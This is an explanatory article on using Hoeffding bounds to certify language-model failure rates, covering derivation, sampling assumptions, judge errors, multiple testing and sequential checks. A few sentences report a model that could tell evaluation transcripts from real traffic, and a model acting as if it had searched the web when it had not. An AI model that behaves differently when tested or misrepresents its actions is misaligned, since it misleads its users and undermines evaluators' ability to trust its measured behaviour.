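# Hoeffding Bounds on the Risk of Language Models: How the Certificate Works and When It Is Too Conservative

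## What is being certified, and from what data

A Hoeffding bound is a limit on how far the average of many independent measurements is likely to stray from its expected value, given only that every measurement lies in a known range. Wassily Hoeffding published it in 1963, and evaluators now use it to bound how often a language model fails. They run the model n times, score each run, average the scores and add a margin that depends on n. The result is an upper limit on the model's true failure rate, which they call a certificate. Calculating it requires no theory of how the model works or why it fails.

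Suppose a company wants an upper bound on the true failure rate of its coding agent, a language model that runs commands and edits files on its own. Testers give the agent 1,000 tasks and score each run 0 if the outcome is acceptable and 1 if it is a failure. Twenty runs fail, so the observed failure rate is 2%. The company can't use 2% as the bound, because a second batch of 1,000 tasks could easily have produced 14 failures, or 27.

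Each run gets a failure score, r, of 0 or 1. *Certifying LLM Agent Risks in Diverse Scenarios*, by Zhang and Kang, lets r take any value from 0 to 1, so a run that fails a quarter of its unit tests could score 0.25. The evaluator decides what counts as a failure, and the choice can change the result a lot. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS had a gibberish rate of 6.10%, which counts towards failure under the broadest of three definitions but not under the strictest.

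The risk, R, is the expected failure score over a stated distribution of interactions. Testers can't observe R directly, so they calculate the empirical risk, which is the average score over the n interactions they tested, here 0.02. When each score r is either 0 or 1, R is the probability of failure. Because r² = r, the variance of a score is R − R², or R(1 − R). At R = 0.02, the variance is 0.0196, which gives a standard deviation of 0.14 for one run. The average of 1,000 independent runs has a standard deviation of 0.14/√1000, or about 0.44 percentage points, equivalent to four to five failures per 1,000 runs.

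The evaluator first picks δ, the highest acceptable probability that the certificate is below the true risk R. A common choice is 0.05. A certificate is any number U, computed from the sample, for which Pr(R ≤ U) ≥ 1 − δ. Hoeffding's certificate is the empirical risk plus a radius of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For the coding agent, the radius is 3.9 percentage points and the certificate is 5.9%.

### What the 95% refers to

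R is a fixed number, and so is the certificate of 5.9% once the testers have computed it, so the certificate is either high enough or not. The 95% probability comes from the sampling. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) states that the randomness is over the draw of the validation set. If the company repeated the test many times, with the same agent and 1,000 new tasks each time, the certificate would vary but R would not, and the certificate would be at or above R in at least 95% of the batches. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains ordinary 95% confidence intervals the same way, as the output of a procedure that covers the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. "There is a 95% chance that this agent fails less than 5.9% of the time" is a different claim, and it would require a prior distribution over R.

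A certificate's coverage is the share of batches in which it is at or above R. A certificate is conservative when it is valid but wider than it needs to be, so that its coverage exceeds 1 − δ. The coding agent is an extreme case. If its true risk is 2%, the Hoeffding certificate can never be too low, because even a batch with no failures gives 3.9%. Coverage is then 100%, although the evaluator allowed the certificate to be too low in 5% of batches. A limit with 90% coverage when 95% was promised is invalid rather than conservative, however wide it looks.

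The agent has to stay the same too. *CELEUS* (2026), a framework for certified evaluation, requires the model to be fixed before anyone draws the evaluation data. If a team tries twenty system prompts on the same 1,000 tasks and certifies the one with the fewest failures, the 5% no longer applies, because the team used the same sample to choose the prompt and to measure its risk. A provider who silently updates the model behind an interface causes a similar problem, and Zollo and colleagues' method requires that no such updates occur.

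What the certificate limits is an average. Over 100,000 further runs under the same conditions the expected number of failures is 100,000 × R, so a limit of 5.9% caps that expectation at about 5,900. Any single run still scores 0 or 1. The average also leaves open where the failures fall: a 2% risk is compatible with a 20% failure rate for one customer in ten and none for the rest. (Zollo and colleagues bound other quantities for this reason, such as the average loss in the worst-off part of the population.)

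Zhang and Kang also offer a guarantee about the next interaction, using conformal prediction. With probability at least 1 − α, the next score will not exceed a limit that the evaluator computes from the past scores. For the coding agent at α = 0.05, that limit is 0, because 98% of the past scores are 0. The next run will therefore succeed with probability at least 95%, where the probability is taken over the random draw of both the past runs and the next one. The limit of 0 is not a tighter bound than the 5.9%, because the two numbers limit different things.

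### Three conditions on the data

Scores must lie in a range that the evaluator knows in advance, as pass-or-fail scores and the fraction of failed tests do. A repair bill in dollars has no known maximum, and dividing by the largest bill so far doesn't fix this because the next one may be larger. The evaluator can instead cap the bill at an amount that everyone agrees on before testing.

The draws must be independent, meaning that one run's outcome carries no information about another's. They must also all come from the same distribution, the one that readers of the certificate care about. Zollo and colleagues ask for validation data drawn independently from the distribution the model will face in deployment, and call this a foundational requirement of the family of methods.

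A fresh random test set comes closest. The company lists every task its customers submitted in October, picks 1,000 at random, and runs the agent once on each, wiping its memory and files in between. The resulting certificate holds for October's tasks, but the sample can't show whether next year's tasks will resemble them.

People usually pick the questions in a fixed benchmark rather than drawing them at random. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gets around this by assuming that the questions were drawn at random from a hypothetical, infinite and unseen "super-population", which is a generous assumption for many benchmarks. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, used the most recent public problems from the programming site LeetCode, and concede that these are a census of one time window rather than a random sample. Independence is often doubtful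 as well. Miller points to reading tests with several questions about one passage, and to repeated answers to the same question.

Production logs have the most realistic inputs. Zhang and Kang allow their independent samples to come from "evaluation or logged interactions", but entries from one user's session tend to succeed or fail together, which breaks independence. Logs can also omit some kinds of traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI, but left out enterprise and API traffic, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and users who had not allowed their data to be used for model improvement, so their rates describe only the traffic that remained. That traffic also did not have one steady distribution. The median variation in misbehavior rates within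 a single deployment was larger than the median change from one deployment to the next, although system prompt updates complicate that comparison.

### The pool and the population behind it

Random sampling restores part of the guarantee for a log. If evaluators pick 1,000 entries at random from a log of a million, the picks are independent even if the entries are strongly correlated, so the certificate holds for the log's average failure score. Random sampling alone does not extend the certificate to the traffic that produced the log.

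*CELEUS* distinguishes the pool risk, which is the average score over the N items in hand, from the population risk, which is the expected score over the underlying distribution. Scoring every item in the pool removes the uncertainty about the pool risk but not about the population risk, because a different pool would have given a different average. To account for this remaining uncertainty, *CELEUS* adds a two-sided Hoeffding correction based on the size of the full pool. If this step alone is allowed a 5% chance of error, the correction is 4.3 percentage points for a pool of 1,000 items and 13.6 for a pool of 100, no matter how many of the items are scored. The correction assumes that the pool is an independent sample from the population, so a hand-picked pool would need a different justification.

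*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, draws the same distinction between "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy". In results on the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond, summarized in NIST's *New Report*, the intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, and some pairs of models may differ significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not on the broader universe of similar questions.

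Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of ignoring the distinction. They ran 16 models on 99 problems, five times each per prompt, and calculated intervals as if the 495 runs were independent trials. The median interval was about 2 times too narrow for performance on new problems and about 2 times too wide for performance on the same 99 problems. Both errors arose because, on average, models passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. A fifth attempt at a problem therefore adds little information about other problems, and results vary little between runs when the problems are fixed.

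Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, considers the extreme case of a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half. Its score is one half on every repetition, so there is no sampling noise, yet an interval designed for randomly drawn problems does not get any narrower. Hoeffding's inequality allows independent scores to have different means, so it remains valid for the fixed benchmark, but it is conservative there.

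If the model were deterministic, running every item in a fixed pool once would make the statistics unnecessary, but determinism is hard to achieve in practice. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports that code generation is not repeatable even at a sampling temperature of 0, which should remove the randomness from a model's choice of words. It also reports that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across 60,000 runs on the benchmark SWE-bench-Verified.

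The right target depends on the claim. Ye recommends the pool for comparing two models on the same published problems or for auditing a fixed corpus. For the company with the coding agent, the right target is almost certainly the population, since customers will not submit the test tasks again.

### What no radius repairs

Everything so far takes the scores as correct. In large evaluations another language model often assigns them, and then the average estimates how often the judge reports a failure. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the relation, which for failures reads

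judged failure rate = R × s + (1 − R) × (1 − t),

where s is the share of real failures that the judge catches and t the share of acceptable runs that it passes. Say R is 10% and the judge catches half of the failures without ever raising a false alarm. The judged rate is 5%. With 100,000 runs the Hoeffding radius is 0.4 points, so the certificate lands near 5.4% almost every time, and almost every time it is too low. More data makes this worse.

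Judges of this quality are in use. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight automated evaluators from the research literature to identical responses from two models under attack. The share of responses marked harmful ran from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on evaluator and model, where a human annotator found 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. The errors went both ways. One classifier missed 21 of the 48 responses that the annotator had marked and added 6 of its own. Another missed 35 and added 45, which leaves its overall rate only about a point off although it overlooked most of the real cases. (There was a single annotator, so the human labels are a reference point and not the truth.)

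Programs that check an agent's work have the same problem. *Veritas* (2026) audited the official checkers of six agent benchmarks and found that some were too strict and more were too lenient. On the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, the checkers for 33 of 146 tasks accepted a near-miss, and in 24 other tasks an agent that did nothing passed the comparison of database states. Lenient checkers are the dangerous ones for a certificate because they record failures as successes.

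Evaluators can correct for a judge's errors by estimating s and t on a human-labelled sample, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does. The Hoeffding radius does not include the uncertainty this correction adds. Fiedler shows that the correction becomes unstable when s + t is close to 1, where the judge does little better than chance.

The other gap is that deployment inputs can differ from test inputs. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves that if a model misbehaves only on inputs that are rare in testing and common in use, no estimate of its deployment risk from a modest number of test samples is reliable. A model may also behave differently if it can distinguish tests from real use. When Williams and colleagues had a model classify transcripts as one or the other, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from conventional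 evaluations as tests, against 5.38% of those from real traffic.

Their remedy was to take real conversations from an earlier deployment and have the new model write the next reply. This method forecast most rates fairly well and one very badly. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web in 1.7 of every 100,000 turns, but after release the rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. They attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated and real environments, and less to changes in what users asked. With 100,000 turns, the Hoeffding radius is about 390 per 100,000, so the certificate would have covered the true rate, but only because the radius is so wide. With 100 million turns, the radius would be 12 per 100,000 and the certificate would have been wrong.

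Zollo and colleagues extend several bounds to the case where the mix of inputs changes, but they need unlabelled examples from the real deployment and assume that the distribution of losses for any given input stays the same.

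## How the Hoeffding certificate is derived and computed

A certificate fails when the sample happens to look much better than the model really is. Let R̂ stand for the empirical risk. For the coding agent with 1,000 runs, the certificate is too low if R̂ lies more than 3.9 percentage points below R. Hoeffding's theorem limits the probability of that event. In its simple form, for n independent scores between 0 and 1 with expected value R, and for any margin ε > 0,

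Pr(R − R̂ ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²).

The right-hand side contains n and ε and nothing else, so a tester can compute it without knowing R or how the scores spread out between 0 and 1. Bentkus (2004), in *On Hoeffding's inequalities*, recounts that the inequalities of the 1963 paper stood unimproved until 1995, when Talagrand inserted missing factors in two of them. (The 1963 paper also has a sharper form, stated with relative entropy, of which this one is a simplification.)

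### The proof, step by step

The proof starts from Markov's inequality: if X is never negative, then Pr(X ≥ c) ≤ E[X]/c. If X reached c more often than that, those cases alone would push its average above E[X]. The inequality is weak when applied directly. Seldin (2026) uses it in the textbook *Machine Learning* to bound the chance of eight or more heads in ten flips of a fair coin and gets 62.5%, while the true probability is 5.5%. Applying Markov's inequality to the squared deviation gives Chebyshev's inequality, which lowers the bound to 28%. Hoeffding's proof applies Markov's inequality to an exponential of the deviation, which gives 17%.

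Pick any positive number s. The average falls short of R by at least ε exactly when the sum of the n differences R − rᵢ is at least nε, and this happens exactly when e raised to s times that sum is at least e^(snε). Markov's inequality then gives

Pr(R − R̂ ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−snε) × E[e^(s(R − r₁)) × … × e^(s(R − rₙ))].

If the scores are independent, the expectation of this product equals the product of the n expectations. Independence enters the proof here and nowhere else, and Seldin warns that without it the proof breaks down and the conclusion can be false. Imagine a log that consists of 1,000 copies of a single run, from a model with a true risk of 10%. Nine times out of ten the log has no failures, and the certificate is 3.9%. (Versions of the theorem for dependent sequences exist, but they put another assumption in place of this one.)

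Each of the n factors now needs a limit of its own, which Hoeffding's lemma provides. For any X that always lies between a and b,

E[e^(s(X − E[X]))] ≤ e^(s²(b − a)²/8).

The exponential curve bends upwards, so between a and b, the known limits of X, it lies below the straight line that joins its endpoints. Replacing the curve with the line can only raise the expectation, and the expectation of a straight line depends only on the mean of X. The worst case is therefore a variable that takes only the values a and b. For that variable, the logarithm of the expectation is a function φ of u = s(b − a). Both φ and its slope are 0 at u = 0, and its second derivative has the form t(1 − t) for some t between 0 and 1, so it never exceeds 1/4. Taylor's theorem then gives φ(u) ≤ u²/8.

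The 1/4 is the variance of a fair coin flip. In effect, the lemma allows for every score to vary that much, even if the model fails only once in a thousand runs.

For scores between 0 and 1, each factor is at most e^(s²/8), and multiplying everything together leaves

Pr(R − R̂ ≥ ε) ≤ e^(ns²/8 − snε).

This holds for every positive s, so the best choice is the s that minimizes the exponent. The exponent is a parabola in s with a minimum of −2nε² at s = 4ε. As Seldin points out, the best s does not depend on the sample, so the evaluator could have fixed it before testing rather than tuning it to the data, which would not have been legitimate.

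To get a certificate, set e^(−2nε²) equal to δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sampling,

R ≤ R̂ + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For the coding agent, ln 20 is 2.996. Dividing by 2,000 and taking the square root gives 0.0387.

The proof does not require the scores to have identical distributions. If their expected values differ, the same steps bound the average of those values, and a shared distribution matters only because it makes that average equal to R. If the scores range from a to b instead of 0 to 1, the radius grows by a factor of b − a. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, give this version as one way to get a lower limit on a trained policy's performance. Two of their simulated robots earn a return between 0 and 1,000, so 1,000 independent trials at δ = 0.05 would give a radius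 of 39 points. They call the bound simple and widely used but note that it can be conservative, and they used tighter bounds in their experiments.

The theorem still holds under one kind of dependence, sampling without replacement. A company that draws 1,000 tasks from October's list would normally not draw the same task twice, so the draws are slightly dependent because each one changes what remains. Hoeffding proved that the expectation of any continuous convex function of the sum, such as the exponential above, is no larger without replacement than with it, so the same limit holds. As Seldin explains, if the tasks drawn so far contain too many failures, the remaining ones contain too few, and later draws pull the average back.

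### One limit or two

The certificate guards only against an R̂ that is too low. The mirror-image inequality, which has the same radius, guards against an R̂ that is too high. An evaluator who wants both limits to hold at once has to divide δ between them, so ln(1/δ) becomes ln(2/δ). At δ = 0.05, this makes the radius 11% wider, or 4.3 percentage points instead of 3.9 for 1,000 runs. An evaluator who uses the two-sided radius but reports only the upper limit still has a valid certificate, but needs 23% more runs to reach the same radius as the one-sided bound. The two-sided correction in *CELEUS* would likewise shrink for a reader who cares only about the upper limit.

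Some questions need bounds on both tails. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), which audits language models that simulate human users, bounds the absolute size of several effects, which can be large in either direction. Its terms also range from −1 to 1, twice the range of scores between 0 and 1. This doubles the radius, so the audit needs four times as many samples to reach the same radius. Comparing two models requires an upper limit for one and a lower limit for the other. Seldin calls using two-sided bounds for everything the "lazy" approach, since careful bookkeeping sometimes avoids the factor of 2.

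### What precision costs

The radius is proportional to 1/√n, like the standard deviation of an average. Using ten times as many runs divides it by about 3.2.

| Runs (n) | Upper limit only, δ = 0.05 | Both limits, δ = 0.05 | Upper limit only, δ = 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.122 | 0.136 | 0.186 |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.019 |

Solving for n instead gives n = ln(1/δ)/(2ε²), rounded up.

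| Target radius | Runs at δ = 0.05 | Runs at δ = 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 150 | 346 |
| 0.05 | 600 | 1,382 |
| 0.02 | 3,745 | 8,635 |
| 0.01 | 14,979 | 34,539 |
| 0.001 | 1,497,867 | 3,453,878 |

Halving the radius takes four times as many runs, but cutting δ fifty-fold, from 5% to 0.1%, takes only 2.3 times as many. Schnitzer and colleagues take advantage of this by allowing each per-task limit an error probability of only 1 in 10,000, which would make a Hoeffding radius 75% wider than at δ = 0.05 for the same number of runs.

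For a fixed margin, Hoeffding's bound on the error probability falls exponentially with the number of samples. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025) applies this bound to a model that proposes L actions, which checkers review to count the hallucinated ones. The inequality bounds the probability that the hallucinated share differs from the true hallucination probability by at least a given margin. For a margin of 10 percentage points in one direction, the bound is 14% at L = 100 and 1.8% at L = 200.

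The table gives the radius, but a company usually has a target for the whole certificate. Suppose the coding agent's true risk is 2% and the certificate must be 5% or less. A radius of 3 points takes 1,665 runs, but with that many the test succeeds only about half of the time, because R̂ exceeds 2% in roughly half of all samples. With 2,500 runs the radius is 2.4 points, so the test can succeed even if R̂ is somewhat above 2%, and it does succeed about 97% of the time.

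Distinguishing between actions with similar success rates takes many runs. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) uses Hoeffding limits to certify which recovery action works best after an agent has gone wrong. On artificial distributions where the best action led by 40 percentage points, the method certified it in 40.5% of cases with 64 runs per action and in 97.9% with 128. With a lead of 6 points, it certified the best action in under 0.1% of cases, even with 512 runs per action. To separate two actions, the lower limit for one must exceed the upper limit for the other, and at 512 runs (with 2.5% of error for each limit) the two radii add up to 12 points. By the same calculation, a lead of 10 points needs about 740 runs per action and a lead of 5 points about 2,950, which agrees with the paper's estimate of hundreds or thousands.

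### Certifying the best of several candidates

When the team certifies the best of its twenty system prompts on the same 1,000 tasks it used to choose that prompt, the certificate's error rate can exceed 5%. If all twenty prompts have a true risk of 50% and succeed or fail independently of one another, the certificate has about a 0.7% chance of being too low for a prompt the team picked beforehand, but about a 14% chance for the best of the twenty.

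The standard repair is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If each of k candidates gets an error allowance of δ/k, then all k certificates hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, and so the winner's certificate holds whichever candidate wins. The radius becomes

√(ln(k/δ)/(2n)).

For 1,000 tasks and δ = 0.05, the margin rises from 3.9 points for one candidate to 5.5 for twenty, 6.2 for a hundred and 9.2 for a million. The union bound doesn't require the candidates' scores to be independent, so the candidates can all be tested on the same tasks. But k, the number of candidates, has to include every candidate that could have won, even those the team dropped. The list of candidates also has to be fixed before the test. If an engineer reads the failures and writes a 21st prompt in response, the relevant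 k is the number of prompts the engineer might have written, which nobody knows.

Alternatively, the team can choose the winner on one half of the tasks and certify it on the other half. With 500 tasks left and a single candidate, the radius is 5.5 points, the same as the union bound gives for twenty prompts. The two radii are exactly equal because doubling ln 20 has the same effect as halving n. At δ = 0.05, splitting gives a smaller radius than the union bound only when there are more than twenty candidates, and the team has half as much data for choosing the winner.

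The shares of δ need not be equal either. The Occam's razor bound, as Seldin calls it, allows any division that adds up to no more than δ, as long as the team fixes it before seeing the data. A team that expects its current prompt to perform best could give that prompt half of δ and split the rest equally among the other nineteen. The current prompt would then have a radius of 4.3 points, and the others would have 5.8 each.

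The same reasoning covers several quantities measured on one model. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) estimates the average response under each of K conditions and uses ln(2K/δ) to set two-sided limits on all of them. Its simultaneous bound uses the size of the smallest group. With 20 conditions and 50 responses in the smallest group, the radius is 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* divides its allowance among M + 2 quantities. It treats the certificate as a target for large audits and reports the results of its exploratory samples only descriptively. In a pilot for *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, with 12 cases and 32 runs per action, one case had a positive certificate on its own, but none did after correction for multiple comparisons.

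All candidates with equal shares get the same radius, whether they fail half the time or almost never. Maurer and Pontil (2009) criticize this in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* for leaving "a uniformly blurred view of the hypothesis class", meaning the set of candidates.

### Checking until the result looks good

Testers often check the certificate as the runs come in and stop once it drops below the target. The theorem doesn't cover this, because its 95% guarantee applies to a value of n chosen in advance, and here n depends on the data. Each check is another chance for a lucky streak to produce a certificate that is too low.

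Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, found this error in most published work on checking systems with partly unknown transition probabilities. The usual procedure collects samples, computes limits, and repeats with the full error allowance until the limits are close enough together. They prove that for any interval of the usual width around the observed average, and for some true probabilities, the chance that the interval contains the true probability at every n is zero once δ is small enough. This is because, by the law of the iterated logarithm, the largest swings of an average shrink like √(ln(ln n)/n), very slightly slower than the radius, so they eventually exceed it.

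For a true risk of 50% and δ = 0.05, the swings in the running average catch up with the Hoeffding radius only near n = e^20, or about 485 million runs. In a more realistic test, where testers check after every run from the 100th to the 10,000th, a standard approximation for random walks puts the chance of at least one certificate below the true risk at roughly 10%, against 0.7% for a single check. At a true risk of 5%, the radius exceeds five standard deviations of the average, so repeated checks would hardly ever produce a certificate that is too low. That result depends on these particular values, and Hoeffding's theorem does not guarantee it.

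If the testers know how many checks they will make, the union bound works again. Ten planned checks, with a tenth of δ each, give a radius of 5.1 points at the 1,000th run. For an open-ended series of checks, the allowances must add up to at most δ, for example δ/(i(i + 1)) for check number i. Allowances that halve each time also add up to δ, but Kueffner and colleagues show that with evenly spaced checks the radius then does not approach zero. With a check every 100 runs, it always stays above 5.9 points.

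A better method makes the limit valid at every n simultaneously. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, build such limits from the same exponential as in Hoeffding's proof. Start with 1 and, after each run, multiply by e^(s(R − rᵢ) − s²/8). By Hoeffding's lemma each factor has an expectation of at most 1, so on average the running product never grows. Ville's inequality extends Markov's to the whole sequence: the probability that such a product ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. Rearranging gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every n at once,

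R ≤ R̂ + ln(1/δ)/(sn) + s/8.

Testers have to choose s in advance, and the natural choice is the value that gives the smallest radius at the number of runs they plan. For a plan of 1,000 runs, s is 0.155 and the radius at the 1,000th run is 3.9 points, the same as Hoeffding's. With the same s, the radius is 5.8 points at 500 runs, compared with Hoeffding's 5.5, and 2.9 at 2,000 runs, compared with 2.7. So testers who know roughly how many runs they will do can stop at any moment with little increase in the radius. The drawback is that the s/8 term doesn't depend on n, so the radius stays above 1.9 points however long the test runs.

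Stitching removes this floor. Howard and colleagues divide the runs into epochs, for example from 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on, and use a separate s in each. Epoch k (counting from 0) gets an allowance of δ/h(k), where the sum of all the 1/h(k) must not exceed 1, and a union bound joins the pieces. For scores between 0 and 1, one of their formulas gives a radius of

0.85 × √((ln(ln(2n)) + 0.72 × ln(5.2/δ))/n).

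| Radius in percentage points, δ = 0.05 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hoeffding, one look at a planned n | 12.2 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| Valid at every n, with s chosen for 1,000 runs | 21.3 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Stitched, valid at every n | 19.0 | 6.2 | 2.0 |

No setting of the epochs is best for every n. *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables* (2020) notes that long epochs make the limit conservative near their start, and that a fast-growing h such as 2^k leaves so little error allowance for large samples that their intervals have essentially 100% confidence. Howard and colleagues recommend their stitched bound only when a closed formula is vital, because numerical methods give somewhat tighter limits.

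### A stitched bound for hallucination control

In February 2026 a stitched bound appeared in a method for controlling hallucinations while a model is in use. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, treats each question separately. R is then the probability that the model's answer to this one question is invalid, over the randomness in how it generates text. The system generates answers one at a time, an automatic verifier scores each as valid or not, and after every answer the system computes

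r = √(ln(2 × log₂(2n)/δ)/(2n)).

If R̂ + r is at or below a chosen risk budget, the system declares the question feasible and returns the next answer it generates. If R̂ − r is above the budget, it declares the question infeasible and returns nothing. It also returns nothing if it reaches a maximum number of samples without a decision. Because the stopping point depends on the data, an ordinary Hoeffding radius would be invalid here, and Mohandas is right to want a bound that holds at every n.

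Mohandas prefers Hoeffding's bound because it assumes nothing about the distribution beyond its range and, in stitched form, remains valid under any stopping rule. The paper adds that verifiers may be noisy, which would make variance-based bounds unreliable. This last reason is weak because no radius, including Hoeffding's, corrects for a verifier's errors. Howard and colleagues also give a variance-based bound that holds at every n for bounded scores.

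At n = 2^k, the formula leaves an allowance of δ/(2(k + 1)). The series 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/6 + 1/8 + … grows without limit, so these allowances add up to more than δ by the fourth term. Howard and colleagues' theorem therefore doesn't support this radius, which at n = 1,000 is 5.5 points, compared with 6.2 from their formula. For a true risk of 50%, the claim that the limit holds at every n with 95% probability is false, because the average eventually falls outside the limit. This has little practical effect in the experiments, which used a budget of 40%, δ = 0.05 and at most 40 samples. For a question whose true risk is just above 40%, the chance of wrongly declaring it feasible within 40 samples is well under 1%.

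In the experiments, Llama 3.3 70B answered short factual questions. The system classified all of the easy questions as feasible after 9.3 samples on average, and all of the hard ones as infeasible after 6.1. Those averages can't come from the formula as printed. R̂ + r doesn't drop to 40% before the 17th sample even if every answer is valid, and R̂ − r doesn't exceed 40% before the 7th even if every answer is invalid. The reported averages therefore don't show how quickly a stitched Hoeffding bound can certify a question.

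## Why the bound is loose when outcomes vary little

The Hoeffding radius is the same for a model that fails half the time and a model that fails once in a thousand runs, even though the second model's observed failure rate varies much less. Over repeated batches of 1,000 runs, the standard deviation of that rate is 1.6 percentage points for the first model and 0.1 for the second. The radius is therefore far too wide for the second model, while it is only somewhat too wide for the first.

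The cause is that Hoeffding's lemma allows every score the largest possible variance, 1/4. A sharper lemma exists. Kearns and Saul proposed it in 1998, and Berend and Kontorovich (2012), in *On the Concentration of the Missing Mass*, refined it and proved it rigorously. Its constant depends on the mean of the score. At a mean of 1/2 it coincides with Hoeffding's, as *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) points out. At a mean of 2% it allows for a variance of 0.123 instead of 0.25, which would shorten the radius by 30%. The actual variance at 2% is 0.0196, so most of the slack remains. (The lemma has to cover deviations in both directions, and a few rare failures can push an average up much further than their absence can pull it down.)

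### The tail factor and the variance factor

We can measure the slack by comparing the Hoeffding radius with zσ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of one score and z is 1.645, the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 5%. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores is approximately normal, so for large n a limit with radius zσ/√n is too low about 5% of the time. Austern and Mackey (2022) show in *Efficient Concentration with Gaussian Approximation* that no rule that is valid at every sample size can have a radius reliably below zσ/√n once n is large.

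Dividing Hoeffding's radius by the normal one cancels n and leaves

[√(2 ln(1/δ))/z] × [1/(2σ)].

The left-hand bracket, the tail factor, is the looseness that comes from bounding the tail with an exponential instead of using the normal tail itself. At δ = 0.05 it is 2.448/1.645, or 1.49. It falls slowly as δ gets smaller, to 1.30 at δ = 0.01 and 1.20 at δ = 0.001. The right-hand bracket, the variance factor, is the looseness that comes from assuming a standard deviation of 1/2 regardless of the actual value.

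| True failure rate | σ | Tail factor | Variance factor | Radius, relative to normal | Runs needed, relative to normal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.500 | 1.49 | 1.00 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 0.300 | 1.49 | 1.67 | 2.5 | 6.2 |
| 2% | 0.140 | 1.49 | 3.57 | 5.3 | 28 |
| 1% | 0.099 | 1.49 | 5.03 | 7.5 | 56 |

Each value in the last column is the square of the value before it, because halving a radius takes four times as many runs. If the coding agent's true risk is 2%, the normal radius at 1,000 runs is 0.73 points. Hoeffding's bound needs about 28,000 runs to reach the same radius.

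Most of the slack in the agent's bound comes from the variance factor. Maurer and Pontil quote Bennett's inequality, which uses the true variance but keeps the exponential tail. For large n, its radius is 2σ times Hoeffding's. If the testers knew that the variance was 0.0196, Bennett's radius would be 1.2 points, compared with Hoeffding's 3.9. In practice they can't know the variance, and estimating it from the same runs makes the radius wider than Bennett's.

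More data doesn't help with either factor. Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada (2026) make this point in *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means* about a wider family of bounds that includes Hoeffding's, calling the family "loose in both these senses". Limits that stay valid while testers watch the results come in have the same problem if they are built from Hoeffding's inequality. *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables* notes that one such sequence of limits does not scale with the true variance.

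### Where the normal comparison breaks down

The normal radius in the table can give too low a limit when testers have to estimate σ from the batch, so the table doesn't justify using it. Suppose the true failure rate is 1% and the testers make 100 runs. In 37% of such batches there will be no failures, so the estimate of σ is 0 and the normal limit is 0%, which is too low. Any batch with at least one failure gives a limit above 1%, so the real coverage is 63% instead of 95%. With 1,000 runs, coverage rises to about 93.4%.

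Some error of this kind is normal at any sample size. Austern and Mackey describe intervals based on the central limit theorem as typically valid only as the sample size approaches infinity. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) found that these intervals performed poorly for the accuracy of medical image classifiers.

The ratio of 56 in the last row therefore applies to tests large enough to contain dozens of failures. In a smaller test, part of the apparent saving is an illusion, because the normal limit is narrower than any valid limit could be. (Exact limits for pass-or-fail scores give the fair comparison there.)

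### How much coverage the certificate really has

Because the bound is loose, its coverage also exceeds the 95% the evaluator asked for. At a true failure rate of 50%, the Hoeffding radius equals 2.45 standard deviations of the average. A normal variable falls at least that far below its mean 0.72% of the time, so coverage is about 99.3%. At a failure rate of 30%, coverage is about 99.6%.

When the true failure rate is 10%, the certificate is too low only if a batch of 1,000 runs contains 61 failures or fewer, where 100 are expected. By the binomial distribution, this happens in about 8 batches per million, while the evaluator had allowed for 50,000. At 1%, as at 2%, the certificate can't be too low with 1,000 runs. For the 1% rate, this remains true until n is almost 15,000. Beyond that, the certificate is too low only if the observed failure rate falls about twelve standard deviations below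 the true rate.

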